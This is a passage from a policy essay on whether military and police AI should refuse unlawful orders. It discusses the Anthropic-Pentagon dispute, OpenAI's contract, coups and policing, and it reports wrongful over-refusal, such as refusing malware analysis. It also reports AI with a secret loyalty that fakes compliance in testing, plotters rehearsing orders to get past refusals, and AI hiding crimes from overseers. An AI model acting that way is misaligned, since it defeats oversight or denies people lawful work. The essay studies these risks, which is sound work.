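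This is a good answer to the complaint about company values. A model that declines to fire on shipwrecked sailors is applying a rule that states adopted and that the United States put in its own military manual. It is a less complete answer to the complaint about machines, because somebody still has to interpret the rule. *Law-Following AI* quotes a textbook by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, which argues that law is legitimate only when its interpreter is "democratically appointed or subject to democratic critique". A language model is not democratically appointed, but it could be subject to such critique if its developer published the legal standard and the reasons for each refusal. In military use, much of that material would be classified.

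If Congress required government systems to refuse certain orders, an official who had those refusals removed would be overriding the legislature. Michael's argument would then count against the official.

### Alarming acts that may be legal

Michael and the supporters of law-following AI both assume that somebody can say whether an order is lawful. Often only the government's own lawyers have done so, working in secret.

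The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) gives two examples. In 2021 an investigation by Senator Ron Wyden's office found that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought access to Americans' location data and used it without a warrant. The Pentagon replied that the agency's lawyers had approved this. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company, but the Court did not decide whether agencies may buy similar data from a broker. A lawyer could argue that the purchase evades the ruling, or that an agency may buy what anybody else can.

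The other example is what intelligence agencies call incidental collection. An agency that monitors foreigners also gathers the communications of large numbers of Americans, and the government maintains that this is legal because the Americans are not the targets. "Incidental" here means secondary rather than accidental, since the agency may know that it will collect the Americans' data.

AI makes such practices more worrying. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) warn that it can automatically combine scattered details, such as a person's location, finances and searches, into a comprehensive picture of their life, and can do so for huge numbers of people. Amodei has said that the law "has not yet caught up" with these capabilities. If each record is legal to hold and no statute clearly forbids combining them, a law-following model has little basis for refusing.

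Anthropic insisted on a vendor restriction that could prevent this kind of surveillance. But Michael's objection is most persuasive here, because the company would be forbidding something that Congress has not forbidden. Anthropic's defenders can fairly respond that Congress has not approved it either, since many surveillance statutes predate the technology. That is a good reason for Congress to act. It does not establish that a company should decide the matter in the meantime, although a company still has no general duty to help.

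### Who interprets the law

| Interpreter | Source of authority | When it can answer | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive counsel | The president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch | Before an operation, with access to secrets | Works for the people whose orders it reviews |
| Courts | The constitution | Usually afterwards, if at all | Many military and intelligence questions never reach a judge |
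| Vendor | Its contract | When it writes its terms or adjusts its filters | Has no public mandate and may misread the law |
| Model that predicts a court's ruling | Borrowed from the court | Within seconds | Often has few rulings to learn from, and every copy may make the same mistake |

#### Government lawyers and courts

The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, though the attorney general usually does this through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If a model accepted every opinion from that office, it would provide no check on a government whose lawyers approved an abuse. In 2002 the office defined torture so narrowly that the Justice Department withdrew the opinion two years later. But a model that ignored the office's opinions would substitute its own reading of the law for that of the officials appointed to advise the government.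 *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject an interpretation issued by the president, or whether this would intrude on presidential power.

Michael left the courts out of his description of how law works, although most American lawyers would give them the last word. Some legal theorists hold that the president need not accept the courts' interpretation as supreme. In practice, many rules binding the executive are also unlikely ever to come before a judge.

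Judges would gain a new kind of power if AI agents followed their rulings automatically. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge changing the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, so that the judge's unusual legal philosophy could affect the whole government. They suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

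#### Vendors

Vendors may not know the law, even though they know their models best. A user on X asked Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, whether its contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyse commercially available data at scale. She answered that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". As The Intercept pointed out, a declassified government report from 2022 describes the Pentagon and other parts of the government collecting such data. Mulligan may have the better view of what the law *should* allow. But if OpenAI had based a filter on her answer, the filter would have refused work that the Pentagon's lawyers considered legal.

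#### A model's prediction of a court

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions, and that acting on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, because this ties its decision to a human institution with authority to interpret the law.

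The agent would have to imagine a court acting in good faith. It could not treat an assassination as lawful because it expected to bribe the judge, hide the evidence or persuade the president to issue a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to a task that federal judges perform. When state law is unclear, a federal court may have to guess how the state's highest court would rule, but it would be improper to base the guess on a rumour that one of the justices takes bribes.

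A prediction is also uncertain, so somebody has to decide how sure the model must be before it refuses. A model might estimate a 99% chance that a court would find an attack on shipwrecked sailors unlawful, and a 40% chance for a purchase of location data. With a threshold of 50%, it would stop the attack and allow the purchase. But another competent lawyer might put the chance for the purchase at 60%, and a model trained on that lawyer's reasoning would block the whole programme. With a threshold of 95%, both models would refuse the attack and leave the purchase to officials and judges.

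The higher threshold is close to the soldier's standard of manifest illegality, and it addresses much of the complaint that a machine is usurping the government's role. However, a model that uses it will help with a great deal of alarming conduct. A model with a 95% threshold would probably take part in the American boat campaign, whose legality is disputed, but refuse to shoot at survivors in the water. A developer should not set the threshold on its own, because it determines how many contested orders the government can carry out.

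Even with a high threshold for refusal, a mistake shared by every copy of the model could stop the same kind of work in every office that uses it, much as a court injunction would, but with no higher court to appeal to. *Law-Following AI* quotes a forecast suggesting that military AI could take no part in truly ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to human forces. That keeps the legal judgement with people, but it may still favour whichever side needs the AI less.

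### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) includes extracts from the agreement and lists three red lines: the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system.

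The same contract allows "all lawful purposes". The extracts mostly reconcile this with the red lines by defining those lines in terms of the government's own rules. OpenAI's models may not control autonomous weapons by themselves if "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires it, the clause does not forbid the use. In that case, OpenAI relies on another safeguard, which is providing its models only through the cloud. It believes a fully autonomous weapon would have to run them on the drone or other equipment in the field.

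After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on stricter surveillance language but had not formally signed it by 3 March, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). The language bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. On its face, this rules out the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases whether or not they were lawful, so the Pentagon accepted the kind of vendor restriction Michael had called undemocratic.

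Critics doubt that the new wording will restrain much. The ban covers surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate", which may leave out incidental collection. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not regard compiling dossiers on citizens as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but the vagueness is plain from the text. OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot check whether it defines these terms.

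#### Keeping today's law in the contract

OpenAI says the agreement holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at signing, even if those rules later change. The extracts support this only in part. They cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The difference may soon matter because, as Crowell & Moring note, Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

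If OpenAI is right about its contract, the Pentagon cannot escape a limit by rewriting its own policy. But the limit would also remain if Congress relaxed the law behind it. It would then be a vendor restriction, and Michael could fairly object that a company was enforcing a law Congress had replaced. A law-following model would avoid this problem if its developer kept the model's knowledge of the law current.

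#### Control of the safeguards

OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the filters and other controls around the model. It can run and update classifiers, programs that detect prohibited uses, and its security-cleared staff help oversee the work. This gives OpenAI more practical power to block an order than Anthropic had, because Anthropic could not see or alter Claude once the Pentagon deployed it.

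If the Pentagon's only concern had been a company's power over operations, it should have found OpenAI's terms harder to accept than Anthropic's. But OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule, which may have mattered more to officials than who ran the filters. Personal relations probably also played a part. Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that an OpenAI official told staff that Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly through blog posts. The June memorandum may make OpenAI's arrangement harder to maintain, because it forbids companies to keep the power to disable a system or materially modify it without the government's approval.

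A few hours before he announced the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply, according to a person at the meeting and a summary seen by Fortune. The following week he told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

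Both statements can be true. Hegseth could decide that an operation is lawful and go ahead with it, using people or another company's model for the part that OpenAI's model declined. The refusal would then limit what the model does without giving OpenAI a veto over the operation, which a defender of elected authority should find much easier to accept. But Altman's assurance about refusals is second-hand and does not appear in the published extracts. It also seems to cover refusals for any reason, so the Pentagon would have agreed to tolerate mistaken safety refusals as well as refusals on legal grounds.

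### The "minimal refusal rates" document

However, a contract document that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit lists the testing and refinement of "Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables. It defines these as models that are designed for national security and "have minimal refusal rates". The document, labelled P00003, updates OpenAI's 2025 agreement to develop prototypes for the Pentagon. A separate page, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, records their agreement to a version with the same number.

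OpenAI says that the document was an early draft from the Pentagon, that it rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. Several facts make it hard to be sure:

- The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received carried a draft label.
- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that this was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation.
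- Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct document, without giving a date.
- A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's denial is broader, since it says it has *never* agreed to such language.

OpenAI's account is plausible, because a signature page that identifies a contract only by number does not prove which draft the parties signed. The lawyer's first answer is evidence against it, but government lawyers handling hundreds of pages can make mistakes. Releasing the signed text would settle the question. The later agreement of 27 February has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. It also blacked out an entire section called "System Oversight", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

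The Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, but it is less clear which refusals it wanted to remove. Khlaaf thinks its wording probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also be a clumsy request for a model that answers ordinary military questions, which many public models refuse. If one instruction in a thousand is unlawful, a model that refused every unlawful instruction and no others would refuse 0.1% of instructions, which a buyer might well call minimal. But the request makes no exception for unlawful orders, so a developer could lower the rate further by training the model to carry them out.

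## What refusal protects against

Supporters of legal refusal are thinking mainly of orders that governments have had trouble getting people to carry out, such as firing on a crowd or arresting an opposition leader without cause. Their case has five premises:

1. Grave abuses of state power need many people to carry them out.
2. Some of those people refuse.
3. Obedient AI would replace them.
4. AI that refuses unlawful orders would restore the check they provided.
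5. The people in command could not simply remove the refusals.

History can test the premises about people. Those about AI depend on forecasts and on how governments buy software.

### How many people an abuse needs

*Law-Following AI* argues that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the military, the police and the civil service to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, adds that even established dictators rely on other people to stay in power.

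The more people a criminal plan needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose everyone who receives a criminal order has a 2% chance of refusing it, independently of the others. A plan that needs ten people then has an 18% chance of meeting at least one refusal, and a plan that needs a hundred has an 87% chance. A single refusal may expose the plan even if it doesn't stop it.

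A few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup, according to Forethought, which counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Davidson explained why in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, drawing on a book by Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so in a coup most of them try to end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore seize the radio stations, announce that the army supports them, and rely on nobody contradicting them. Some call the senior commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and see whether anyone objects.

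A coup therefore needs a few people to act and many others to do nothing. Governing afterwards takes much more cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power after discontent spread through the rest of society. The premise about numbers holds best for abuses that continue for months across a whole country, such as mass arrests, and is weakest for a single killing by a small team.

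### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of C Company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting enemy fighters, but found mostly old men, women and children. They killed between 175 and 500 of them. *Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) recounts how Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing from above and landed several times to help the villagers. He argued face to face with Lieutenant Calley, who told him to mind his own business. Thompson then told his crew to shoot any American soldiers who fired on him or the villagers, and went to bring villagers out of a bunker.

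A few of the roughly one hundred C Company soldiers at My Lai refused to fire, but most took part or stood by, and the killing went on. The massacre is therefore poor evidence that soldiers can be relied on to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, though it is better evidence that one determined person can save lives.

Thompson also did more than refuse. Nobody had ordered him to kill anyone, so a legal refusal system in his helicopter would have had no order to decline. Rifles that would not fire on unarmed villagers might have prevented much of the massacre, but Thompson, watching from the air, had to intervene.

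Probasco and Jang imagine a "Thompson drone" that would recognise unarmed civilians and warn the troops below by text message or synthetic voice. They call it a "coach" if the soldiers can ignore it and an "enforcer" if they cannot. A drone that reported the commander to headquarters would fall between the two, while one that threatened to shoot, as Thompson did, would clearly be an enforcer.

They do not recommend building an enforcer. They say it is unclear whether one would reduce civilian harm, and that a commander might ignore a drone that only gave warnings, or shoot it down. Legal refusal is less powerful than what Thompson did, but its mistakes are less dangerous in most settings. A system that wrongly refuses to fire leaves a lawful target unharmed, while an armed enforcer that misreads a scene could kill soldiers who have done nothing wrong.

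### When security forces stop obeying

Stephan and Chenoweth's 2008 article *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a regime, end an occupation or secede. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, defections by security forces more than quadrupled the chances of success. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a defection only if the forces stopped carrying out the regime's orders on a large scale.

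Defections occurred in about 52% of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of successful violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants sometimes withdraw their support when soldiers do not, as happened in several of the European revolutions of 1989.

These figures do not show that refusals caused the victories. If soldiers want to be on the winning side, as Singh argues, some will defect because the regime is already falling. The data may also leave out campaigns that a regime crushed at the start. Stephan and Chenoweth call their causal claims tentative.

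Crabtree and Holbein (2026) have since challenged this work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*. They re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which has the same title as the article. They report that the book misstated some results and that its main finding, the advantage of nonviolent over violent campaigns, does not hold under modest changes to the statistical model. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists an August working paper by Chenoweth and Stephan whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

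The case for legal refusal requires only that disobedience by security forces makes a difference, regardless of who is right about nonviolence. Dahl (2016) agrees in *Military Defection* that campaigns are much more likely to succeed when large parts of the security forces side with the protesters. The fourfold figure is best treated as a rough indication.

Disobedience also takes several forms. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) found that nonviolent campaigns made security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support. Desertion and changing sides were more likely during violent campaigns. A police officer who arrives late, searches the wrong street and reports that nobody was there has refused an order without saying so. Much of this behaviour may have little to do with legality. Officers shirk because they are frightened,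 sympathise with the crowd or have a relative in it.

### Replacing people with loyal AI

Forethought expects that even leaders with no plan to seize power will want AI systems that put their instructions first. In one of its scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival country. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief, and everyone is in a hurry. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict.

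Davidson told Filan that a president could defend an army of robots loyal to one person as normal, since existing drones follow orders and no one has expected them to check whether those orders are legal. He thinks such an army would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text forbids it, because its drafters did not have robots in mind.

Such an army would also appeal to rulers because loyal machines would not defect. Rulers have long tried to protect themselves from their own security forces through measures that political scientists call coup-proofing, but Dahl found that forces were more likely to defect from rulers who had used a wide range of these measures.

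The full scenario requires robots that can replace soldiers and AI that outperforms human experts. No armed force has yet replaced its soldiers this way, but AI can replace desk workers much sooner. Armed forces already use it to translate intercepted calls. A surveillance programme that once needed 500 linguists might soon need 20, which would leave 480 fewer people who could object or tell a journalist.

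When Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said about 10% but called the number "very made up". He explained it as roughly two uncertain steps, each about 40% likely, which would give 16%. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because either a government or an AI company might carry out the coup. He gave no time limit. The estimate is an informed guess, and it includes some coups that legal refusal in government systems would not prevent.

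A company's leaders might give an AI system a secret loyalty to themselves. The system would refuse unlawful orders during testing but later carry out unlawful orders from those leaders. A policy of legal refusal cannot rule this out, because the system would have been built to fake compliance with the policy.

### Why lawsuits and prosecutions are not enough

A government could instead let AI systems obey unlawful orders, then punish the officials who gave them. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that the threat of punishment would restrain officials as much as it does now.

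A human official who breaks the law risks prison, and the victim may also be able to sue. A US statute, Section 1983, allows suits against state officials who violate constitutional rights. A *Bivens* action, named after a Supreme Court case, is the equivalent for federal officers, but it is available in only a few situations. These lawsuits deter weakly because immunities protect many officials and governments often pay the damages for others. Prosecution is a stronger deterrent, although a president can pardon federal crimes.

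None of this deters an AI system. A victim cannot even sue one under Section 1983, because it is not a "person" as the statute defines it. If no official is personally liable, the state has no damages to pay on an official's behalf. In the article's example of a prison run by an AI warden, an injured prisoner might therefore get nothing.

Prosecutors could still pursue the human who gave the order, but building a case would be harder. They often persuade a subordinate to testify in return for a lighter sentence, and they could not offer an AI henchman that deal. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the AI might erase its memory, or hide its crimes even from its principal so that the principal could plausibly deny knowing about them. If the order came from the president, there may be nobody to prosecute, because the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity for official acts in *Trump v. United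 States* (2024). That immunity makes subordinates' fear of prosecution more important.

A tamper-proof log of every instruction could solve part of this problem, because it would be better evidence than a frightened officer's memory. But the log is useful only while independent prosecutors and judges can act on it, and the leaders of a successful coup would probably control both.

O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want a restraint that works before the act. They point out that under US law, people with felony convictions generally cannot join the FBI or the armed forces and usually cannot get a security clearance. They propose a similar rule for AI, which would bar any agent from certain government roles until whoever wants to deploy it demonstrates that it rigorously follows the law.

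### How much of the check refusal would restore

A law-following system might resist flagrant crimes better than people do. The best models in Mavi and colleagues' tests refused more than 98% of prompts that plainly asked for war crimes. Those models might give in to a persistent user, but most of C Company also gave in to Calley at My Lai and went along with murder.

A system that refuses only illegal orders would be a worse replacement for people who obstruct orders for other reasons. Officers who felt sorry for protesters might arrive late to clear a square, but the system would clear it efficiently if the order were lawful. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they cannot fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI, a government could investigate every tax return and building permit belonging to its opponents. This selective enforcement may be illegal, but a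 system that saw one file at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them.

Leaders can also dismantle a democracy through mostly legal steps. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, whose leaders filled the courts and legislature with loyalists and changed the law to concentrate power in the executive. An AI system that followed each new law would have little to refuse until late in the process. Forethought therefore wants some rules that go beyond existing law. It tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that no single person should control enough of them to stage a coup.

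Even a correct refusal might not stop a coup. Davidson thinks plotters could succeed with 10% of the military's AI systems secretly loyal to them if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The inactive systems would resemble the commanders in Singh's account who sat silently through the meeting. To make a difference, they would have to keep following orders from the lawful government, or at least tell people they had been asked to take part.

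It is also much safer for a plotter to test a machine than a person. Asking a colonel to join a coup is dangerous because the colonel may report the conversation. With private access to a copy of the model, a plotter could try many versions of an order until one worked, and the same wording might then work on every other copy. Rehearsals that help honest planners foresee refusals can therefore also help plotters get around them. Forethought warns that leaders might use AI to write legal justifications that other AI systems would accept. Restricting access to the model and keeping records of rehearsals outside the commander's control would make it harder to find such workarounds.

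For these reasons, legal refusal would restore only part of the check that people provide. It should work best against orders that are plainly criminal and hard to disguise, such as an order to shoot unarmed protesters.

### Who could take the refusals out

The most doubtful premise is that commanders could not remove the refusals, because developers can train most of them out of a model. The people who might arrange for this do not all work in the same place.

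| Who | What they could do | What might stop them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's executives | Order a version without refusals, or use one kept for internal research | Staff who object, rules requiring several people to approve changes, outside audits |
| The agency buying the model | Ask for fewer refusals, or switch to a supplier that offers them | A statute, the legislature's control of funding, publicity |
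| Technicians with a copy of the model | Retrain it after delivery | Access controls, checks that the model has not changed |
| A commander using it | Lie about the facts, split the order into harmless-looking parts, or use another tool | Logs that somebody independent reviews |

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards, but it gives several reasons to expect some to survive. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Safeguards that have few drawbacks are harder to justify removing. Many leaders may also be opportunists, who would seize power if the means were already available but would not spend months preparing.

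The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that contract terms are weaker protection than Forethought hoped. Hegseth could not rewrite the company's usage policy, but he could exclude the company and turn to OpenAI. But the dispute was about vendor restrictions, and a government would find it much more embarrassing to demand a model that would help with crimes.

Removing the refusals would also take time. People would have to write the training data, run the training and approve the result, and any of them could object or leak the plan. A few dozen engineers would be a weaker check than thousands of soldiers, and Forethought fears that AI may replace the engineers too. But if a statute required the refusals, removing them would itself be illegal, and people might learn of the removal before the leader gave the altered system any criminal order.

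#### Outside testing

Outside testers could make it harder to remove refusal secretly. Forethought recommends that several independent groups test models in a wide range of scenarios, including absurd ones. It also wants auditors to examine a model's internals, training data and training code, because a system with a secret loyalty might behave perfectly in ordinary tests.

Testing helps only if the armed force then uses the version that passed. Forethought suggests checking this with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the numbers that make up a model. Changing any of those numbers would almost certainly change the code. A court or a legislative committee could keep the fingerprint of the approved version and have inspectors compare it with that of the version in use. This would reveal tampering but not prevent it. The inspectors would also need access to classified systems,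 and a leader planning a coup would have good reason to deny it, although a sudden denial would at least be a warning.

#### Several suppliers

Buying from several suppliers can strengthen or weaken the check, depending on how the systems are connected. Emil Michael wanted several suppliers so that the Pentagon would have an alternative if one failed or refused. Davidson wants the suppliers' systems to check one another. In his example, OpenAI's system controls a military robot and Anthropic's can shut it down.

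Suppose each of two models refuses 90% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones, and that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 10% | 1% |
| Two models, and the commander needs only one to accept | 19% | 0.01% |
| Two models, and both must accept | 1% | about 2% |

Michael's arrangement almost eliminates wrongful refusals but nearly doubles the unlawful orders that get through. Davidson's does roughly the opposite. In practice the differences would be smaller, because models trained in similar ways make similar mistakes.

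An armed force could use both arrangements for different tasks. An air-defence battery could let either of two models fire, while a system that controls armed robots inside the country could require both models to agree. Buying from several suppliers does not determine which arrangement the force chooses, so supplier diversity alone is not a safeguard against abuse.

### Refusal as insurance

The break-even condition for refusal uses averages to compare the harm that correct refusals prevent with the harm that wrongful refusals cause. It is least informative about the abuses that worry Forethought, because the orders behind them are unlikely to arrive at a steady rate. A democracy's leaders may give no orders to arrest legislators for decades, then give a hundred in one night.

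This clustering has several causes. A leader who plans to seize power needs many illegal acts at once. Wars and disasters provide emergency powers and a reason to demand obedience. Forethought also expects crises to reduce scrutiny and lead armed forces to deploy AI hastily, with weak safeguards.

A lack of attempted coups does not show that legal refusal is useless, just as ten years without a fire do not show that about fire insurance. An armed force's records for ten quiet years might list a thousand wrongful refusals and no attempted coups, and an official could easily conclude from them that the feature was useless. The records would also omit any leader who never tried a coup because the systems would have refused to help.

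Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the force gives its AI systems a million instructions a year and they wrongly refuse one in 10,000. They would wrongly refuse 5,000 instructions in 50 years. If the chance of a coup in that period is Davidson's 10%, and legal refusal would prevent one coup in ten, refusal lowers the chance of a coup by one percentage point. It is then worth having if a coup would be more than 500,000 times as bad as the average wrongful refusal.

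If a wrongful refusal wastes an hour of an officer's time, 500,000 of them waste about 250 years of one person's work. The loss of constitutional government would surely be worse. If one wrongful refusal in a thousand leads to a death, a coup would have to be at least as bad as 500 deaths for refusal to be worthwhile, which still favours refusal. If the systems wrongly refused 1% of instructions, the threshold would rise to 50,000 deaths, and a planner could reasonably ask for better evidence than Davidson's guess.

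Arguments of this form can justify almost any harm from refusals if the imagined disaster is large enough. They also leave out the possibility that wrongful refusals will cluster in crises too, because lawful emergency orders often resemble unlawful ones. US law, for example, allows a president to use troops against some insurrections, and a cautious system might mistake such an order for the start of a coup. A wrongful refusal would do the most harm then, since the insurrection might be a coup attempt by someone else.

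Exempting missile interceptors from legal refusal would barely weaken its protection against coups, because someone planning a coup needs systems that watch people, arrest them and guard buildings. But refusal offers no protection if the leader can disable it before ordering those systems to take part, so its value depends heavily on who controls it.

### When breaking the law is right

Filan raised a different worry with Davidson, that the law can "be followed too much". American colonists broke British law to become independent, and they might never have succeeded if every soldier and official in 1776 had been a law-following machine. Filan added that some countries today are authoritarian enough that people should be able to break away from them. He also said that constitutions are often unclear, and joked that he was only 90% sure the US Air Force was constitutional, since the text mentions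 only an army and a navy.

Davidson accepted much of this. He had assumed that a sensible design would let people change the law through legal means, perhaps including a way for a state to secede, but he agreed that even a careful version might lock in too much. He said he had not thought much about how often lawbreaking had done good, or whether mature democracies still needed it.

He also argued that nobody can avoid the choice, because an automated army's training will already contain some answer to what happens if California illegally declares independence and much of the country approves. Today, he said, a power struggle would decide the matter more or less at random. He hoped AI could do better by weighing everyone's interests, or by predicting how judges acting in good faith would rule.

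O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics because there is wide agreement about the sources of law. Asking AI to weigh everyone's interests would give up that agreement. It would also revive the complaint that a company had chosen an army's values. And if an AI may depart from the law when it judges that the future would benefit, a clever plotter can try to persuade it to do so.

Legal refusal does not by itself require a system to enforce every law. A system can decline to help a governor secede without agreeing to bomb the state capital. It would still carry out a lawful order to suppress the secession, but so would a system that obeyed every order. Both systems would therefore handle lawful but unjust orders worse than soldiers who might refuse them out of conscience, and Filan's objection counts against replacing the soldiers with either.

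The objection applies to legal refusal when an order is illegal but morally right. A general in a dictatorship might order AI systems to release political prisoners whom the law condemns, and a law-following system would refuse. A dictatorship's laws may also authorise the abuses that refusal is meant to prevent. The argument from legitimacy in *Law-Following AI* is about the law of republics, so it gives little reason to want AI systems that follow a dictator's statutes. Such systems might still refuse to commit war crimes if their designers included international law in the laws they follow.

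## How the balance differs in policing

A wrongful refusal usually does less harm in policing than in war. Most police work that a language model can help with is desk work, and where courts function, a judge often has to approve the intrusive parts in advance. But the harm would be uneven, because a few specialist units would face most of the wrongful refusals.

| | War | Policing |
| --- | --- | --- |
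| Time to respond to a refusal | Seconds in air defence, days in strike planning | Seconds in an armed confrontation, hours to months in most investigations |
| Role of courts | They seldom rule on a strike, and then only afterwards | They approve many searches beforehand and may review them again at trial |
| Who suffers from a wrongful refusal | Troops and the people they defend | A victim waiting for help, or a detective with a backlog |
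| Who suffers from a missed refusal | Civilians near the target, captured fighters | Suspects, prisoners and bystanders, usually under the same government as the officer |
| Adversary | An armed force that may have its own AI | Anyone from an armed gang to a shoplifter |
| Main law | International humanitarian law | Constitutional law, criminal law and local police rules |

### Warrants, emergencies and force

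If a system refuses to search a suspect's phone because the officer has no warrant, the officer can apply for one. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), Chief Justice Roberts described a Kansas county where judges had signed and returned emailed warrants in less than 15 minutes. Many courts are slower, and a complicated application takes longer to write, but even a day's delay rarely ruins an investigation.

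Some searches can't wait for a warrant. US law, for example, lets officers enter a house without one if someone inside seems to be in danger. A system that required a warrant every time would refuse lawful searches in the cases where delay does the most harm.

Refusal can also help the police directly. American courts often exclude evidence that officers found through an unlawful search, so a system that declines to run one may save the prosecution.

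The law on force is much stricter for police than for soldiers. A soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter who is running away, but under *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a US police officer may not use deadly force against a fleeing suspect without good reason to believe that the suspect poses a serious threat to others. A model that had learned only the law of war would fail to recognise many unlawful orders in domestic policing. At a siege, where hostages might be present, an armed police robot would have as little time to assess an order as an air-defence battery does.

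Police law also varies by place. Some American cities forbid their police to use facial recognition and others allow it, so a model sold to several forces has to identify which force each request comes from.

### Lawful work that a cautious model may refuse

A detective may need a summary of messages in which an adult grooms a child, a translation of a bomb-maker's notes, or an explanation of what a program on a seized laptop does. These are ordinary evidence tasks, but they look much like the requests that safety training teaches models to decline. In the cyber-defence competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused about a third of requests to analyse malware, and refused more often when students said they were authorised.

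Models have some reason to distrust users who claim to be police. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who abused its Claude models, describes a French-speaking criminal who ran a shop for stolen payment cards on a web domain that imitated the French national police. A police force can largely solve this problem by giving officers verified accounts on its own system, provided the developer has trained the model to take that verification into account.

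Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child-protection unit has 5,000 message threads to summarise and that a person needs six minutes for each. If the model refuses 30% of them, staff have to spend 150 hours reading those 1,500 threads themselves. A suspect may be abusing another child during that time, and staff are exposed to material they could otherwise have avoided.

US law requires child-abuse images in a criminal case to stay in the custody of the government or the court. It may therefore be right for a model on a company's public servers to reject the images, but this reason would not apply if the same model ran on a police server.

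The main refusal studies tested military and cyber-defence requests, so they do not show how often police meet wrongful refusals. Police have one advantage over armies in measuring the problem, because judges have already ruled on a great many searches. A tester could give a model the facts that officers had before each search, hide the ruling, and count how often the model refused searches the court upheld or accepted ones the court rejected. This test would over-represent disputed searches, since nobody asks a judge to rule on routine ones.

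### Searches and reports that it should refuse

A missing warrant is easier for software to detect than a disproportionate air strike. A warrant is a document with a date and a scope, and a system can check whether it covers a particular phone. The system also needs information about whether the owner consented or another exception applies, but those are mostly questions of fact that an officer can answer.

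O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine a longer chain, in which AI investigators apply for a warrant and then collect digital evidence, perhaps by hacking into the target's devices. The investigators pass the evidence to AI prosecutors, who draft the complaint for human lawyers to approve. A false statement in the warrant application could pass through the whole chain, because the judge and every later agent would rely on it. The first agent's refusal to write it would be worth more than any later check.

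Whether a system can recognize an order to falsify a report depends largely on what the officer tells it. An order to write that a suspect reached for a weapon is manifestly unlawful if the officer adds that the suspect did not, but if the officer leaves that out, the system cannot detect the lie. A system that could compare the draft with the officer's body-camera video would catch more of these lies, but it would also flag some honest reports where the camera was pointing the wrong way.

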